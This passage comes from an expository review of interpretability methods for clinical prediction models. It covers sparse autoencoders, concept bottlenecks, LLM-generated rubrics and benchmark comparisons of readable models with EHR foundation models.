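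Defenders can accept the name "summary". A summary leaves things out on purpose but may still reveal a fault, as the unexplained COPD code does. A developer looking for errors can use a summary that isn't right for every patient, because the developer can check each suspicion with an experiment. Rudin's argument is much stronger for a doctor at the bedside, who usually has no time for experiments and needs to know whether this explanation is right for this patient. Ghassemi and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2021, when they called explaining predictions for individual patients a "false hope".

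Explanation methods also disagree. Caterson and colleagues found that SHAP often ranked inputs differently from permutation importance, and that the studies rarely discussed the difference. Permutation importance measures how much worse a model does when one input's values are shuffled. Programs often use LIME's method to calculate SHAP values, so some agreement between those two is expected, but one team took it as a sign that its explanations were stable.

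Six studies trained a readable model to imitate the opaque one, but only one measured how well the imitation worked. In that study, the readable model accounted for 68 percent of the variation in one model's predictions and 57 percent in another's. Another study used a small decision tree to explain a random forest that predicted dementia, and reported that people who fail to identify three animals in a memory test have a 95 percent chance of developing the disease. The 95 percent figure comes from the small tree, but readers could easily mistake it for a fact about patients.

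A dishonest developer could hide a model's use of ethnicity from LIME and most versions of SHAP. These methods test a model on altered records, some of which are impossible, such as a 50-year-old who has smoked for 45 years. The developer could build a model that detects such records and ignores ethnicity for them, but uses it to make predictions for real people. Caterson and colleagues cite an attack that concealed the role of ethnicity in the COMPAS data. This is a risk for an auditor who depends on a vendor's explanations, but much less so for a hospital that explains its own model.

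Experiments can show whether an explanation method identifies inputs that matter to the model. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared explanation methods on five networks that predict outcomes from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. They replaced the measurements each method ranked highest with the patient's nearest other value for the same variable, and recorded how much the prediction changed. A larger change means the method found more influential measurements.

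| Method | Basic transformer | Same, pretrained | HyMaTE | BAT | STraTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| TimeSHAP (SHAP for sequences) | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| Attention weights | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.051 | not tested | 0.016 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| Yeo and colleagues' sparse autoencoder | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.097 | 0.043 | 0.016 |

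Attention weights did better than random choice on every network where the team tested them, but their score was almost two-thirds lower on a pretrained version of the same transformer. The team's own method came first on four networks and tied for second-last of the listed methods on the fifth. Because results varied this much between networks, a hospital would have to test explanation methods on its own model.

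Tests like this partly answer Durán and Jongsma's objection that a doctor has no reason to believe a second program's explanation of the first. They give the doctor a reason to trust the explanations on average, but they don't identify the patients for whom the explanation is wrong.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Attribution shows which inputs influenced a prediction, but not how the network combined them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for the combinations. Sainsbury and colleagues trained SAEs on their 14.5-million-parameter transformer, which reads coded records and predicts the next event. Their method has five steps:

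1. The transformer reads a record and produces a vector h of 384 numbers at each event.
2. The SAE's encoder calculates a score for each of 3,072 features: a = W₁h + b₁.
3. The top-K rule keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The result is z.
4. The decoder rebuilds the vector from those 16 features: ĥ = W₂z + b₂. Each column of W₂ is one entry in the dictionary, a direction of length 1 in the space of 384 numbers.
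5. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the reconstruction loss, ‖h − ĥ‖², the sum of the squared differences between the original vector and the rebuilt one.

A small example has vectors of two numbers, a dictionary of three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), and room for only one active feature. If h is (4.1, 2.9) and each score is the dot product of h with a direction, the scores are 4.1, 2.9 and 5.02. The top-K rule keeps the third, and the decoder rebuilds the vector as 5.02 × (0.8, 0.6), or about (4.02, 3.01), with a loss of about 0.02. If many patients with heart damage have vectors that point in this direction, the third feature may come to stand for heart damage, although neither of the two original numbers does.

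The top-K rule is essential because an SAE with 3,072 features for 384 numbers could otherwise reconstruct every vector perfectly from arbitrary mixtures of features. Limiting how many features it can use for each vector forces it to learn directions that each account for a lot of the vector on their own.

This approach also avoids the problem with rotation. An SAE learns directions instead of relying on the axes, so rotating all the vectors and the dictionary together would leave the fit unchanged. To name a feature, researchers look at the events where it is most active. Sainsbury and colleagues found one feature that responded to high troponin, a sign of heart damage, together with a high white blood cell count and electrolyte replacement. Another responded to three kinds of sedative that patients on ventilators often receive together.

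### Features of a record model

These two features came from the sixth layer, where features respond to about 30 types of event on average. The SAEs' reconstructions accounted for practically all of the variation in the vectors at the input, but at the sixth layer they accounted for only 85 percent in outpatient records and 90 percent in hospital records.

The missing part matters for prediction. Sainsbury and colleagues averaged the features over each patient's record and used them in a logistic regression to predict death. They did the same with the original vectors, which they call dense, and with simple counts of events. For hospital patients, they used only the first 48 hours of data, to keep late signs of death out of the input. For outpatients, they used one year of records to predict death within three years.

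| Data | SAE features, AUROC | Dense vectors, AUROC | Event counts, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU (intensive care, 208 hospitals) | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| MIMIC-IV (one hospital) | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| INSPECT (outpatients) | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

On eICU, using the SAE features barely reduced performance, and the difference of 0.009 is well within the margin of error. On INSPECT and MIMIC-IV, the features did worse than a regression on event counts. The INSPECT comparison is based on only 41 deaths, but the MIMIC-IV gap of 0.078 is large. A hospital with data like MIMIC-IV's would get better predictions from the regression, whose inputs already have names, than from the SAE features.

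The features looked far better when the team used whole records, reaching 0.998 on eICU compared with 0.967 for the dense vectors. Leakage probably explains this, since a feature that isolates an order for comfort care nearly reveals the outcome. Even with whole records, the dense vectors predicted length of stay in the outpatient data much better than the features did, accounting for 67 percent of the variation compared with 13 percent. Sainsbury and colleagues suggest that the top-K rule keeps strong signals about distinct events and discards the many weak signals that together represent quantities.

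A feature with a convincing name may also play little part in the model's calculation. To test this, the team took features that responded to a high INR, which indicates slow blood clotting. Warfarin, a blood thinner, raises the INR, and the transformer's simulated patients showed this effect. In four experiments, the team switched off or weakened the features and simulated the patients again. In three, the effect of warfarin changed by 1.8 to 3.1 times as much as when they altered random features. In the fourth, it changed in the opposite direction. All four results fell within the range for random features, so the team could not show that the model relied on the named features.

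Mu and Chen used the same kind of intervention to repair a model. Their network reads discharge notes and predicts death within 30 days, and it can pick up on templates and separators that reveal nothing about the patient. A language model labelled each SAE feature as clinical or as an artefact. The program then subtracted the artefacts from the network's vectors during further training:

h̃ = h − Σ zⱼdⱼ

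where the sum covers the artefact features, zⱼ is a feature's activity and dⱼ is its direction. Mu and Chen report better predictions than from the same networks without this step. The idea resembles the way Caruana and colleagues corrected the asthma term in their pneumonia model, but the correction is less complete. Whatever the SAE fails to rebuild passes through unchanged, including any artefact it didn't find.

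### Glyph

Holland and colleagues built Glyph, which uses SAE features to look for early signs of disease. Its encoders take abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory values as input instead of coded histories, so its results may not apply to models like Sainsbury's. The team trained one SAE for each type of data on 14,652 patients at Stanford's main hospital and obtained 4,285 features. To name a feature, a language model compared 20 examples with high activity and 20 with little or none. The team then tested the name by having the language model sort new examples with it.

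Next, the researchers tested whether each feature was associated with any of 141 diseases that first appeared one to four years after the scan. This required 604,185 tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 30,000 would have been significant by chance, so the researchers divided the threshold by the number of tests. They found 4,463 associations involving 397 features. They then froze the dictionary and applied it to other patients.

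| Patients | Associations tested | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 3,667 others at the same hospital | 4,463 | 69.3% |
| 17,224 at a community hospital | 4,463 | 74.3% |
| 6,085 at the Mayo Clinic | 3,109, without laboratory features | 54.7% |

For example, a feature for cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) was associated with later liver cancer in all four groups. An increase of one standard deviation in the feature multiplied the odds by 1.6 to 2.6.

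Separate features also let researchers check for confounding, which is hard to do with a whole vector. For example, fluid in the abdomen may appear to predict liver cancer only because cirrhosis causes both. Holland and colleagues adjusted each association for up to ten other features and for facts such as age and smoking, and 26.8 percent of the 4,463 associations remained in the original patients. The feature for abdominal fluid lost 54 of its 68 associations, while the one for cirrhosis kept six of its nine associations with liver disease. The team stresses that the remaining associations are not necessarily causal and that the results depended on which features it allowed into the adjustment.

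The feature associated with the most diseases, 96 of the 141, has no satisfactory name. It comes from the CT scans and concerns the region around the liver and bile ducts. Patients who had had their gallbladder removed tended to have high values, but this didn't explain the associations, and most of them reappeared in all three groups of new patients. The feature may be a sign of disease that radiologists have overlooked, but it doesn't yet help a doctor explain a prediction.

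### Whether retraining would find the same features

Glyph's replication rates show that a fixed feature predicts the same diseases in new patients, but not that another training run would produce the same feature. Suppose cirrhosis and abdominal fluid both predict liver cancer everywhere. One training run might learn a feature for each, and another might learn a single feature that mixes them. If researchers applied either dictionary at a new hospital without retraining it, its features would still predict liver cancer, because cirrhosis and abdominal fluid predict it there too. Both dictionaries could therefore have high replication rates even though their features differ.

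To find out which they are, researchers have to retrain the SAE from different random starts, ideally on different patients as well, and match the features. Sainsbury and colleagues did this with three random starts. They counted two features as the same if the cosine between their directions was above 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The 21 percent mentioned earlier is the share of features that recurred in all three runs at the sixth layer; at the input, the share was 42 percent. The team advises against treating individual features as reliable markers of disease. The features that didn't recur may still be meaningful, since there may be many good ways to divide up the same vector, just as several point scores for breast lesions were equally good. But if a feature appears only with some random starts, its name is a weak basis for telling a patient why her risk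 is high.

Other designs may be more stable. Yeo and colleagues restricted each feature to a few clinical variables and time periods. When they retrained the dictionary, the average cosine similarity between matching features was 0.735, and 82 percent of the variables overlapped. These figures are not directly comparable with the 21 percent, because an average can be above 0.7 even if many features fall below that threshold.

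Broad categories seem to stay more stable after retraining. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, looked for directions in language models that correspond to 17 chapters of disease codes, such as circulatory or respiratory disease. The directions were much the same with a newly trained dictionary as with an existing one, with an average cosine of 0.835. But the team constructed each direction using the diagnosis codes on discharge notes, so the labels helped keep the directions stable. A concept bottleneck goes further and builds the labels into the model during training.

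According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully, but now concentrates more on research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

The features stay the same as long as the hospital keeps both the encoder and the dictionary fixed. When the vendor retrains the encoder, the old dictionary no longer fits the new vectors, so someone has to train a new dictionary and name its features again. An auditor comparing the two dictionaries may find that most features in the old one have no counterpart in the new one.

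## Building patient representations that people can read

Developers can name the features of a patient representation before training, instead of training a sparse autoencoder and naming its features afterwards. Machine learning still turns the record into the representation, but every feature has to stand for something a clinician would recognise, such as fluid overload or a recent fall.

### Concept bottlenecks

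The best-known design of this kind is the concept bottleneck. One model predicts named concepts from the record, and a second predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, credit the idea to a 2020 paper by Koh and colleagues. Koh's team identified arthritis by first predicting signs that radiologists look for, such as a narrowed joint space.

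Developers often train both models together by minimising

L(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ Lⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

Here x is the record, g(x) is the list of predicted concepts and f(g(x)) is the predicted outcome. The first term measures the error in predicting the true outcome, y. The second adds up the errors in predicting the true concepts, cⱼ, and λ sets their weight. Training therefore requires the true value of every concept for every patient, which an ordinary encoder doesn't need.

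Suppose a bottleneck predicts readmission for the invented woman of 67 with diabetes and heart failure.

| Concept | Predicted value | Weight | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −3.00 |
| Fluid overload | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Poor kidney function | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Lives alone | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Total | | | −0.69 |

The total corresponds to a risk of 33 percent. If her doctor examines her and finds no sign of fluid overload, he can change the 0.9 to 0, which lowers the total to −2.04 and the risk to 12 percent. He couldn't make this correction with a patient vector. But he still can't see why the first model produced the 0.9, since that model may be as opaque as any other encoder.

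### Hidden information in named values

A concept's value can carry information that its name doesn't suggest, a problem called concept leakage. For example, the first model might give 0.99 for fluid overload to patients who have it and will be readmitted, and 0.90 to patients who have it and won't be. A reader would take both values to mean "yes", and the penalty for predicting 0.90 instead of 0.99 is small. But if the second model gives the concept a weight of 50, the difference of 0.09 multiplies the predicted odds of readmission by 90. Training both models together encourages leakage because it improves the prediction of the outcome.

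Leakage also makes corrections dangerous. A doctor who agrees with the model that a patient has fluid overload might confirm it by changing 0.90 to 1. That adds 5 to the log-odds and multiplies the odds by almost 150.

Developers can reduce the problem by training the first model on the concepts alone before training the second. A predicted value of 0.7 for a concept may still reflect other facts in the record, such as a long list of earlier admissions. Rounding each value to yes or no removes most of this extra information but discards the model's uncertainty.

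There is most to gain from leakage when the named concepts don't contain enough information to predict the outcome, because a strict bottleneck can then be very inaccurate. Sved and Lu (2026), in *SHIFAMIND*, assigned 50 diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries using 160 concepts, such as fever and low blood pressure. A strict bottleneck had an average AUROC of 0.699 and an average F-score of 0.164, compared with 0.942 and 0.712 for their own design, which lets more information through.

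### Finding missed lung failure

Narain and colleagues tried to solve the shortage of concepts by extracting more from clinical notes. They wanted to identify past patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure that hospitals often fail to code. An expert clinician reviewed the records of 1,953 intensive care patients and judged that 1,030 had ARDS.

The basic bottleneck used 21 measurements and facts from each record to predict 14 concepts, most of which were standard scores for how badly the lungs, circulation, kidneys or brain were failing. The team then had a language model, Llama 3, answer eight yes-or-no questions about the notes, such as whether the patient had pneumonia. These answers went directly to the model that predicts the outcome.

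| Model | Accuracy without notes | Accuracy with notes | AUROC without notes | AUROC with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Boosted trees | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The share of ARDS cases that the bottleneck found rose from 0.69 to 0.89. But a plain logistic regression improved just as much when given the same answers, so the gain came from the notes, not the bottleneck. The regression is also easier to follow, because the bottleneck uses a neural network to estimate organ failure scores that hospitals can calculate with a fixed formula.

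Some of the gain may be circular. One of the eight answers was the language model's overall impression of whether the patient had ARDS, and the discharge summaries it read may state the diagnosis. Narain and colleagues argue that the notes are independent of the labels, but the expert who assigned the labels had read the notes first. This matters less for labelling old records than it would for predicting ARDS in advance, when no discharge summary exists. The ARDS answer can't explain the whole gain, though, because adding the pneumonia answer alone raised accuracy to 0.76.

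The pneumonia answer was often wrong, however. Experts found pneumonia in only 56 percent of the patients for whom the language model answered yes. The figure was 53 percent for heart failure and 24 percent for pancreatitis, although the model found more than 90 percent of the true cases of each. One likely reason is that software divided the notes into chunks and recorded a yes if the model answered yes for any chunk. A doctor who takes a yes for pneumonia at face value will be misled almost half the time, even though the answer helps to identify ARDS.

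The evidence that the extra concepts reduced leakage is mixed. Narain and colleagues point to a rise from 0.08 to 0.21 in the mutual information between the predicted and true outcomes. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity helps predict another, so it would also rise if leakage made the predictions more accurate. They also measured how much more information the predicted concepts contained than the true ones. Averaged over the 14 concepts, this excess rose from 0.012 to 0.020 for information about the outcome but fell from 0.015 to 0.010 for information about other concepts.

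The team then tested correcting the model's concept values. Because concepts are related, they also tried adjusting the others in proportion to their correlation with the corrected one. With these adjustments, inserting the true values fixed all 22 missed cases and all 55 false alarms. However, the team made corrections only for patients whom the model had misclassified, so any change large enough to flip the prediction counted as a success. In the basic bottleneck without these adjustments, true values fixed 24 of 77 missed cases, and inserting the average value fixed 26. A fairer test would also correct concepts for patients whom the model had classified correctly, and count how many predictions became wrong.

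### A rubric from 40 patients

A concept bottleneck needs people to choose the concepts. Demirel, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning*, give this job to a language model. It writes a rubric, a form that specifies which facts to extract from a record and how to write them down. The method has five steps:

1. Software writes out each patient's record as text, with the most recent visits first.
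2. A clustering program sorts training patients who had the outcome into 20 groups of similar records, and does the same for those who didn't. It picks the most central patient from each group, which gives 40 varied examples.
3. A language model reads the 40 records with their outcomes and writes the rubric.
4. A language model or a computer program fills in the rubric for every patient.
5. A downstream model learns to predict the outcome from the completed rubrics.

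For low blood sodium, the rubric calls for the three latest sodium results, the lowest result in the past 90 days, kidney function, recent intravenous fluids, and drugs that can lower sodium, such as thiazide diuretics. The rubric contains no decision, unlike the rules that language models wrote for Medical Heuristic Learning.

Demirel and colleagues call this a global rubric because every patient gets the same form. They also tested local rubrics, in which the language model writes a separate summary of each patient under fixed headings, such as the main risk factors and an overall impression of the risk.

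They compared the methods on 15 tasks from EHRSHOT, a public benchmark with the records of 6,739 Stanford patients. The main comparison was with CLMBR-T, a transformer version of CLMBR that its developers had trained on the records of 2.57 million patients. The table gives mean AUROCs for downstream models with access to all the training labels.

| Representation | All 15 tasks | Hospital operations (3) | New diagnoses (6) | Laboratory results (5) |
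|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code counts | 0.689 | 0.741 | 0.754 | 0.595 |
| Record as plain text | 0.699 | 0.775 | 0.709 | 0.657 |
| CLMBR-T | 0.725 | 0.818 | 0.697 | 0.727 |
| Global rubric, filled in by a language model | 0.763 | 0.786 | 0.756 | 0.791 |
| Global rubric, filled in by a program | 0.756 | 0.790 | 0.752 | 0.776 |
| Global rubric, turned into named features | 0.751 | 0.756 | 0.742 | 0.799 |
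| Local rubric | 0.772 | 0.802 | 0.770 | 0.789 |

Every method did poorly on the remaining task, predicting abnormal chest X-rays. Rubrics did better than CLMBR-T overall, but CLMBR-T was the best at predicting hospital operations (transfers to intensive care, long stays and readmissions). Demirel and colleagues suggest that it had learned typical sequences of hospital events from the millions of patient timelines it was trained on.

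For new diagnoses, the global rubric hardly improved on code counts. Almost nine-tenths of its overall advantage over the counts came from the laboratory tasks, probably because the rubric includes test results and the counts don't.

Rubrics also helped when labels were scarce. With outcome labels for only the 40 selected patients, the mean AUROC was 0.717 for local rubrics and 0.700 for global ones, compared with 0.657 for CLMBR-T. Much of this method's success comes from the language model's general medical knowledge. When the model wrote a global rubric without seeing any patients, the AUROC with all labels was 0.751, only 0.012 lower than with the 40 examples.

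### From readable text back to unnamed numbers

Most of these methods turn the readable rubric back into an opaque representation before making a prediction. A separate model converts the completed rubric into an embedding, and a logistic regression predicts the outcome from the embedding. A doctor can read that a patient's creatinine is 1.12, but can't tell how much this contributed to the predicted risk.

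Before computing the embedding, the software adds a question, such as whether the patient will develop lupus within a year, and an instruction to answer yes or no. The embedding may therefore reflect the embedding model's own prediction of the outcome as well as the facts in the rubric.

Only the tabular version passes named features to the downstream model. A program converts each rubric into 147 to 450 features, depending on the task, and gives them to boosted trees. The tabular version's average AUROC is 0.012 lower than the embedded global rubric's, but an auditor can check the named features the model receives.

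| Version | What an auditor can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Local rubric | Each patient's summary against the record | Why the language model chose those facts, and how they affect the risk |
| Global rubric, filled in by a language model | The shared form and each patient's answers | Why an answer is wrong, and how the answers affect the risk |
| Global rubric, filled in by a program | The form, the answers and the code that produced them | How the answers affect the risk |
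| Global rubric, turned into named features | All of the above, and every input to the downstream model | How the boosted trees combine the inputs |

With the tabular version, an auditor can also change one named feature and run the model again. This test would be worth running on the features that record whether a field's value is missing. Nearly every field has one, so the model can still use doctors' decisions about which tests to order. An auditor can find these features by name and remove them.

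Reading the rubric can also raise useful questions. The rubric for predicting a new diagnosis of high blood pressure includes whether the patient takes drugs that lower blood pressure. Some patients take them for other reasons, but others may already have high blood pressure that nobody has coded. The model could then be predicting when a doctor will enter the code rather than who will become ill. The rubric also includes grades of risk factors as major, moderate or minor, which are judgements rather than facts from the record.

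To make the whole chain readable, developers would have to replace the boosted trees with a transparent model, such as a short regression or an additive model with few terms. Each answer would also need a link to its source passage and a definition precise enough for two clinicians to give the same answer.

### Questions that clinicians can answer themselves

Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, came close to building such a chain. Their system, HACHI, uses a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about patients' notes and answer them for every patient. It keeps the questions that most improve a logistic regression. Clinicians and data scientists then review the questions, weights and errors, and change the instructions before the next round.

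The researchers used HACHI to predict which children with head injuries had a brain injury, starting with 400 who did and 400 who didn't. The first five-question model had an AUROC of 0.92, but two of its questions looked suspicious. One asked whether the note mentioned a standard scale of consciousness, which depends on how staff write notes. The other asked about a brain bleed, which doctors usually discover only from a scan. The researchers investigated and found that many of the children had come from other hospitals already diagnosed.

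After the team removed children with earlier scan results and changed how the questions were worded, the AUROC fell to 0.90. In the new model, a normal consciousness score raised the predicted risk, so the team required each weight to have the sign that medical knowledge would suggest. They then found that the model worked much better at one hospital than at the other, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.71. Giving the two hospitals equal weight in training raised the lower figure to 0.80.

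The final model had an overall AUROC of 0.91 and five weights:

| Question about the child | Weight |
|---|---|
| Loss of consciousness? | 1.58 |
| Altered mental state? | 0.73 |
| Headache? | 0.25 |
| Head trauma? | 0.08 |
| Normal gait? | −0.22 |

PECARN, the rule that doctors most often use for these children, had an AUROC of 0.75 on the same notes. PECARN was designed to miss as few injuries as possible, which puts it at a disadvantage on this measure, but HACHI also raised fewer false alarms when both found the same share of injuries. In a second project, a ten-question model for kidney injury after surgery had an AUROC of 0.73, and 0.76 in patients from a later period, compared with between 0.64 and 0.67 for an existing score.

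Each round took the team only one to two hours of review. A doctor could answer the brain injury model's five questions at the bedside, so the hospital wouldn't need a language model to make predictions. However, the weights come from a language model's answers about written notes, and a doctor examining a child may answer differently. Half of the children in the original data had a brain injury, far more than in an ordinary emergency department, so a hospital would also have to recalibrate the risks. Feng and colleagues say the models still need testing on new patients in real time.

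### Missing evidence and misleading names

A readable form can leave out an important fact. The rubric for low sodium has a field for chronic kidney disease, with instructions to write "No" if the record doesn't mention it. A patient whose kidney disease appears only in another hospital's records would get a "No", and a doctor might reasonably conclude that she doesn't have the disease.

Long records create further gaps. Demirel and colleagues cut off the plain-text version of each record at 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words). Because the latest visits come first, the cut removes the oldest ones. If a hospital filled in its rubrics from shortened records, the rubrics might omit a heart attack from ten years ago.

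*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) measured how record length affects language models that answer questions about patients. One strong model's accuracy fell only slightly, from 96.4 percent for the shortest quarter of records to 93.8 percent for the longest. Another model could not accept as much text as the longest records contained, and its accuracy fell from 92.6 to 6.2 percent. A hospital therefore has to check extraction separately for patients with long records, who are often the sickest.

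The readable part of a system may also have no effect on its predictions. SHIFAMIND displays a score for each of its 160 concepts, but these scores come from a separate part of the network that does not affect the predicted diagnosis codes. The codes depend on a list of 768 unnamed numbers, which the network builds from passages related to the concepts. If a clinician changed the score for fever from 0.9 to 0, the predicted codes would stay the same. Anyone can test for this by changing a displayed score and checking whether the prediction changes.

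Even when a named feature drives the prediction, it may be poor evidence. In *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026) represented CT scans by their similarity to 376,194 phrases from radiology reports, then used those similarities to predict 221 conditions recorded in patients' health records. One phrase about calcium deposits in the aorta and the heart's arteries was the top feature for 20 conditions, including urinary tract infection and major depression. It was probably a sign of age or general ill health.

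Because the features had names, the researchers could see this and restrict the model to findings that clinicians considered relevant. Across 86 conditions, the mean AUROC was 0.751 with the restriction and 0.741 without it.

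## How much accuracy readable models give up

Wu and colleagues lost no accuracy when they restricted their CT model to findings that clinicians considered relevant. Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that this is common. She says that on well-prepared structured data with meaningful features, neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than readable models such as logistic regression or a rule list.

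London and other defenders of opaque models think that readable models do give up accuracy and that patients die as a result. Their clearest example is cancer. *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (Park, Pang et al., 2025) cites five-year survival of 44 percent for pancreatic cancer found early and 3 percent for pancreatic cancer found late. If an encoder could identify more of these patients in time than a readable model could, a rule that allowed only readable models would let some of them die. The dispute therefore depends on how much of the predictive information a readable model can use when its inputs are named facts.

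### The Rashomon set

Rudin's theoretical argument concerns the Rashomon set, which is the set of all models that predict almost as well as the best one. The name comes from a Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. With L(f) for the error rate of a model f, f* for the best model and ε for a small tolerance, the set contains every f for which

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

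Rudin argues that if many models fit the data about equally well and make varied predictions, at least one of them is probably simple. The two breast lesion scores described earlier, for example, fit about equally well.

Noisy outcomes make the set larger. Suppose a model captures the true pattern of who will be readmitted, but chance reverses the outcome for a share ρ of patients. A simpler model that disagrees with it about a share d of patients has an error rate of

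ρ(1 − d) + (1 − ρ)d = ρ + d(1 − 2ρ)

If outcomes contain no noise, a small decision tree that disagrees with the best model about 4 percent of patients is 4 percentage points less accurate. If chance reverses 30 percent of outcomes, the gap shrinks to 0.04 × 0.4, or 1.6 points, because the best model is right about only 70 percent of those patients and the tree is right about the other 30 percent. With a tolerance of 2 points, the tree therefore belongs to the Rashomon set only in the noisy case. Small datasets widen the set further, since a test on a few hundred patients can't reliably distinguish models whose error rates differ by a point.

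Readmission is noisy in this sense because it depends on things that records rarely contain, such as whether anyone is at home to help. But the argument only compares models that receive the same inputs. An outcome that looks random given ten named facts may be partly predictable from a sequence of thousands of events. The theory can't show how often this happens, and it doesn't make a good simple model easy to find.

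Early evidence supported Rudin's position. Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed published comparisons in 2019 and found no benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction in the well-conducted ones. But most EHR foundation models came later, and they learn from much more of the record than a conventional clinical regression does.

### Eight tasks on EHRSHOT

Many recent comparisons use EHRSHOT, the Stanford benchmark of 15 tasks on which Demirel and colleagues tested their rubrics. It has a fixed split of its 6,739 patients into training, validation and test sets, so different teams can compare their results on a public leaderboard. It was also released with a version of CLMBR. Its weakness is its small size. With one prediction per patient, the lupus task has only about 100 cases, including those used for training.

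In *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025) compared three approaches on eight of the tasks. For the first, they sorted diagnoses and drugs into 388 categories, such as ischaemic heart disease and beta blockers. They counted each category separately for the past year and for all earlier years, which gave 776 named inputs. They trained two models on these counts, LightGBM (boosted trees) and TabPFN (a transformer already trained on millions of artificial tables).

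In the second approach, the same two downstream models used CLMBR's patient vectors as input. In the third, a language model summarised each record and a smaller text model predicted the outcome from the summary. The table shows the AUROC of the best version of each approach, using each patient's earliest prediction date.

| Task | Counts | CLMBR | Language-model summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay of a week or more | 0.816 | 0.795 | 0.811 |
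| Transfer to intensive care | 0.844 | 0.825 | 0.844 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.741 | 0.696 | 0.776 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.917 | 0.859 | 0.861 |
| Hypertension | 0.729 | 0.703 | 0.682 |
| Heart attack | 0.766 | 0.718 | 0.770 |
| High blood fats | 0.732 | 0.707 | 0.713 |
| Lupus | 0.704 | 0.719 | 0.837 |

Counts performed best on five of the eight tasks, language-model summaries on three and CLMBR on none. Two of these results are practically ties: counts led by 0.0004 for intensive care, and the summaries led by 0.004 for heart attack. The result against CLMBR is much clearer, with counts doing better on seven of the eight tasks whether the downstream model was LightGBM or TabPFN, so the difference came from the patient representation. When the latest prediction date was used instead, counts performed best on four of seven tasks, the summaries on two and CLMBR on one.

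Grouping the codes into 388 categories improved the count-based models on every task, so the medical knowledge in those categories contributed to this result. Gao and colleagues also examined LightGBM with SHAP on four tasks and found that the five most influential inputs for each task came from the past year. They suggest that the fine-grained order of events, which encoders can use and counts mostly discard, may matter little for these outcomes. However, they did not try logistic regression on CLMBR's vectors, the combination that worked best for Steinberg and colleagues.

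### Logistic regression on the same benchmark

Pang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CEHR-XGPT*, reprint leaderboard results that do include logistic regression on counts. They add their own foundation model, CEHR-XGPT, which they trained at Columbia University's medical centre and adapted to the Stanford data. These results may include several predictions per patient, so they are not directly comparable with those of Gao and colleagues.

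| AUROC | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | CLMBR | CEHR-XGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.701 | 0.799 | 0.848 | 0.850 |
| Hospital stay of a week or more | 0.704 | 0.783 | 0.814 | 0.844 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.751 | 0.741 | 0.810 | 0.805 |
| **Average, hospital operations** | 0.719 | 0.774 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| Heart attack | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.729 | 0.762 |
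| Coeliac disease | 0.758 | 0.723 | 0.557 | 0.668 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.856 | 0.824 | 0.813 | 0.834 |
| Hypertension | 0.689 | 0.637 | 0.718 | 0.736 |
| Lupus | 0.793 | 0.703 | 0.747 | 0.806 |
| High blood fats | 0.720 | 0.699 | 0.675 | 0.747 |
| **Average, new diagnoses** | 0.749 | 0.719 | 0.707 | 0.759 |

Logistic regression trailed CLMBR by 0.105 on hospital operations, a large gap, but led it by 0.042 on new diagnoses, where it also did better than boosted trees. Most of its lead over CLMBR comes from coeliac disease, which was present in only 1.3 percent of the examples, and the lead shrinks to 0.011 without that task. CEHR-XGPT did better than the regression on new diagnoses by only 0.010 on average, and did worse on coeliac disease and pancreatic cancer.

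The amount of accuracy a hospital gives up by using a readable model therefore depends on what it wants to predict. With this regression, it would give up very little when predicting new diagnoses but a lot when predicting transfers to intensive care.

### A larger test at Columbia

Small datasets like EHRSHOT may favour either simple models or encoders already trained on millions of other patients. Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, ran a larger test using the records of about 6.7 million Columbia patients and the hospital dataset MIMIC-IV. They trained six foundation models of about 120 million parameters on each dataset, froze them, and fitted a logistic regression to their vectors using up to 100,000 labelled examples.

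The competing models were logistic regression and boosted trees, each with two sets of named features. One set contained age and counts of events. The other added summaries such as the lowest and highest test result over several time windows. The disease tasks were deliberately hard because the models had to predict future cases among people already at risk, such as schizophrenia among young people with another psychotic disorder.

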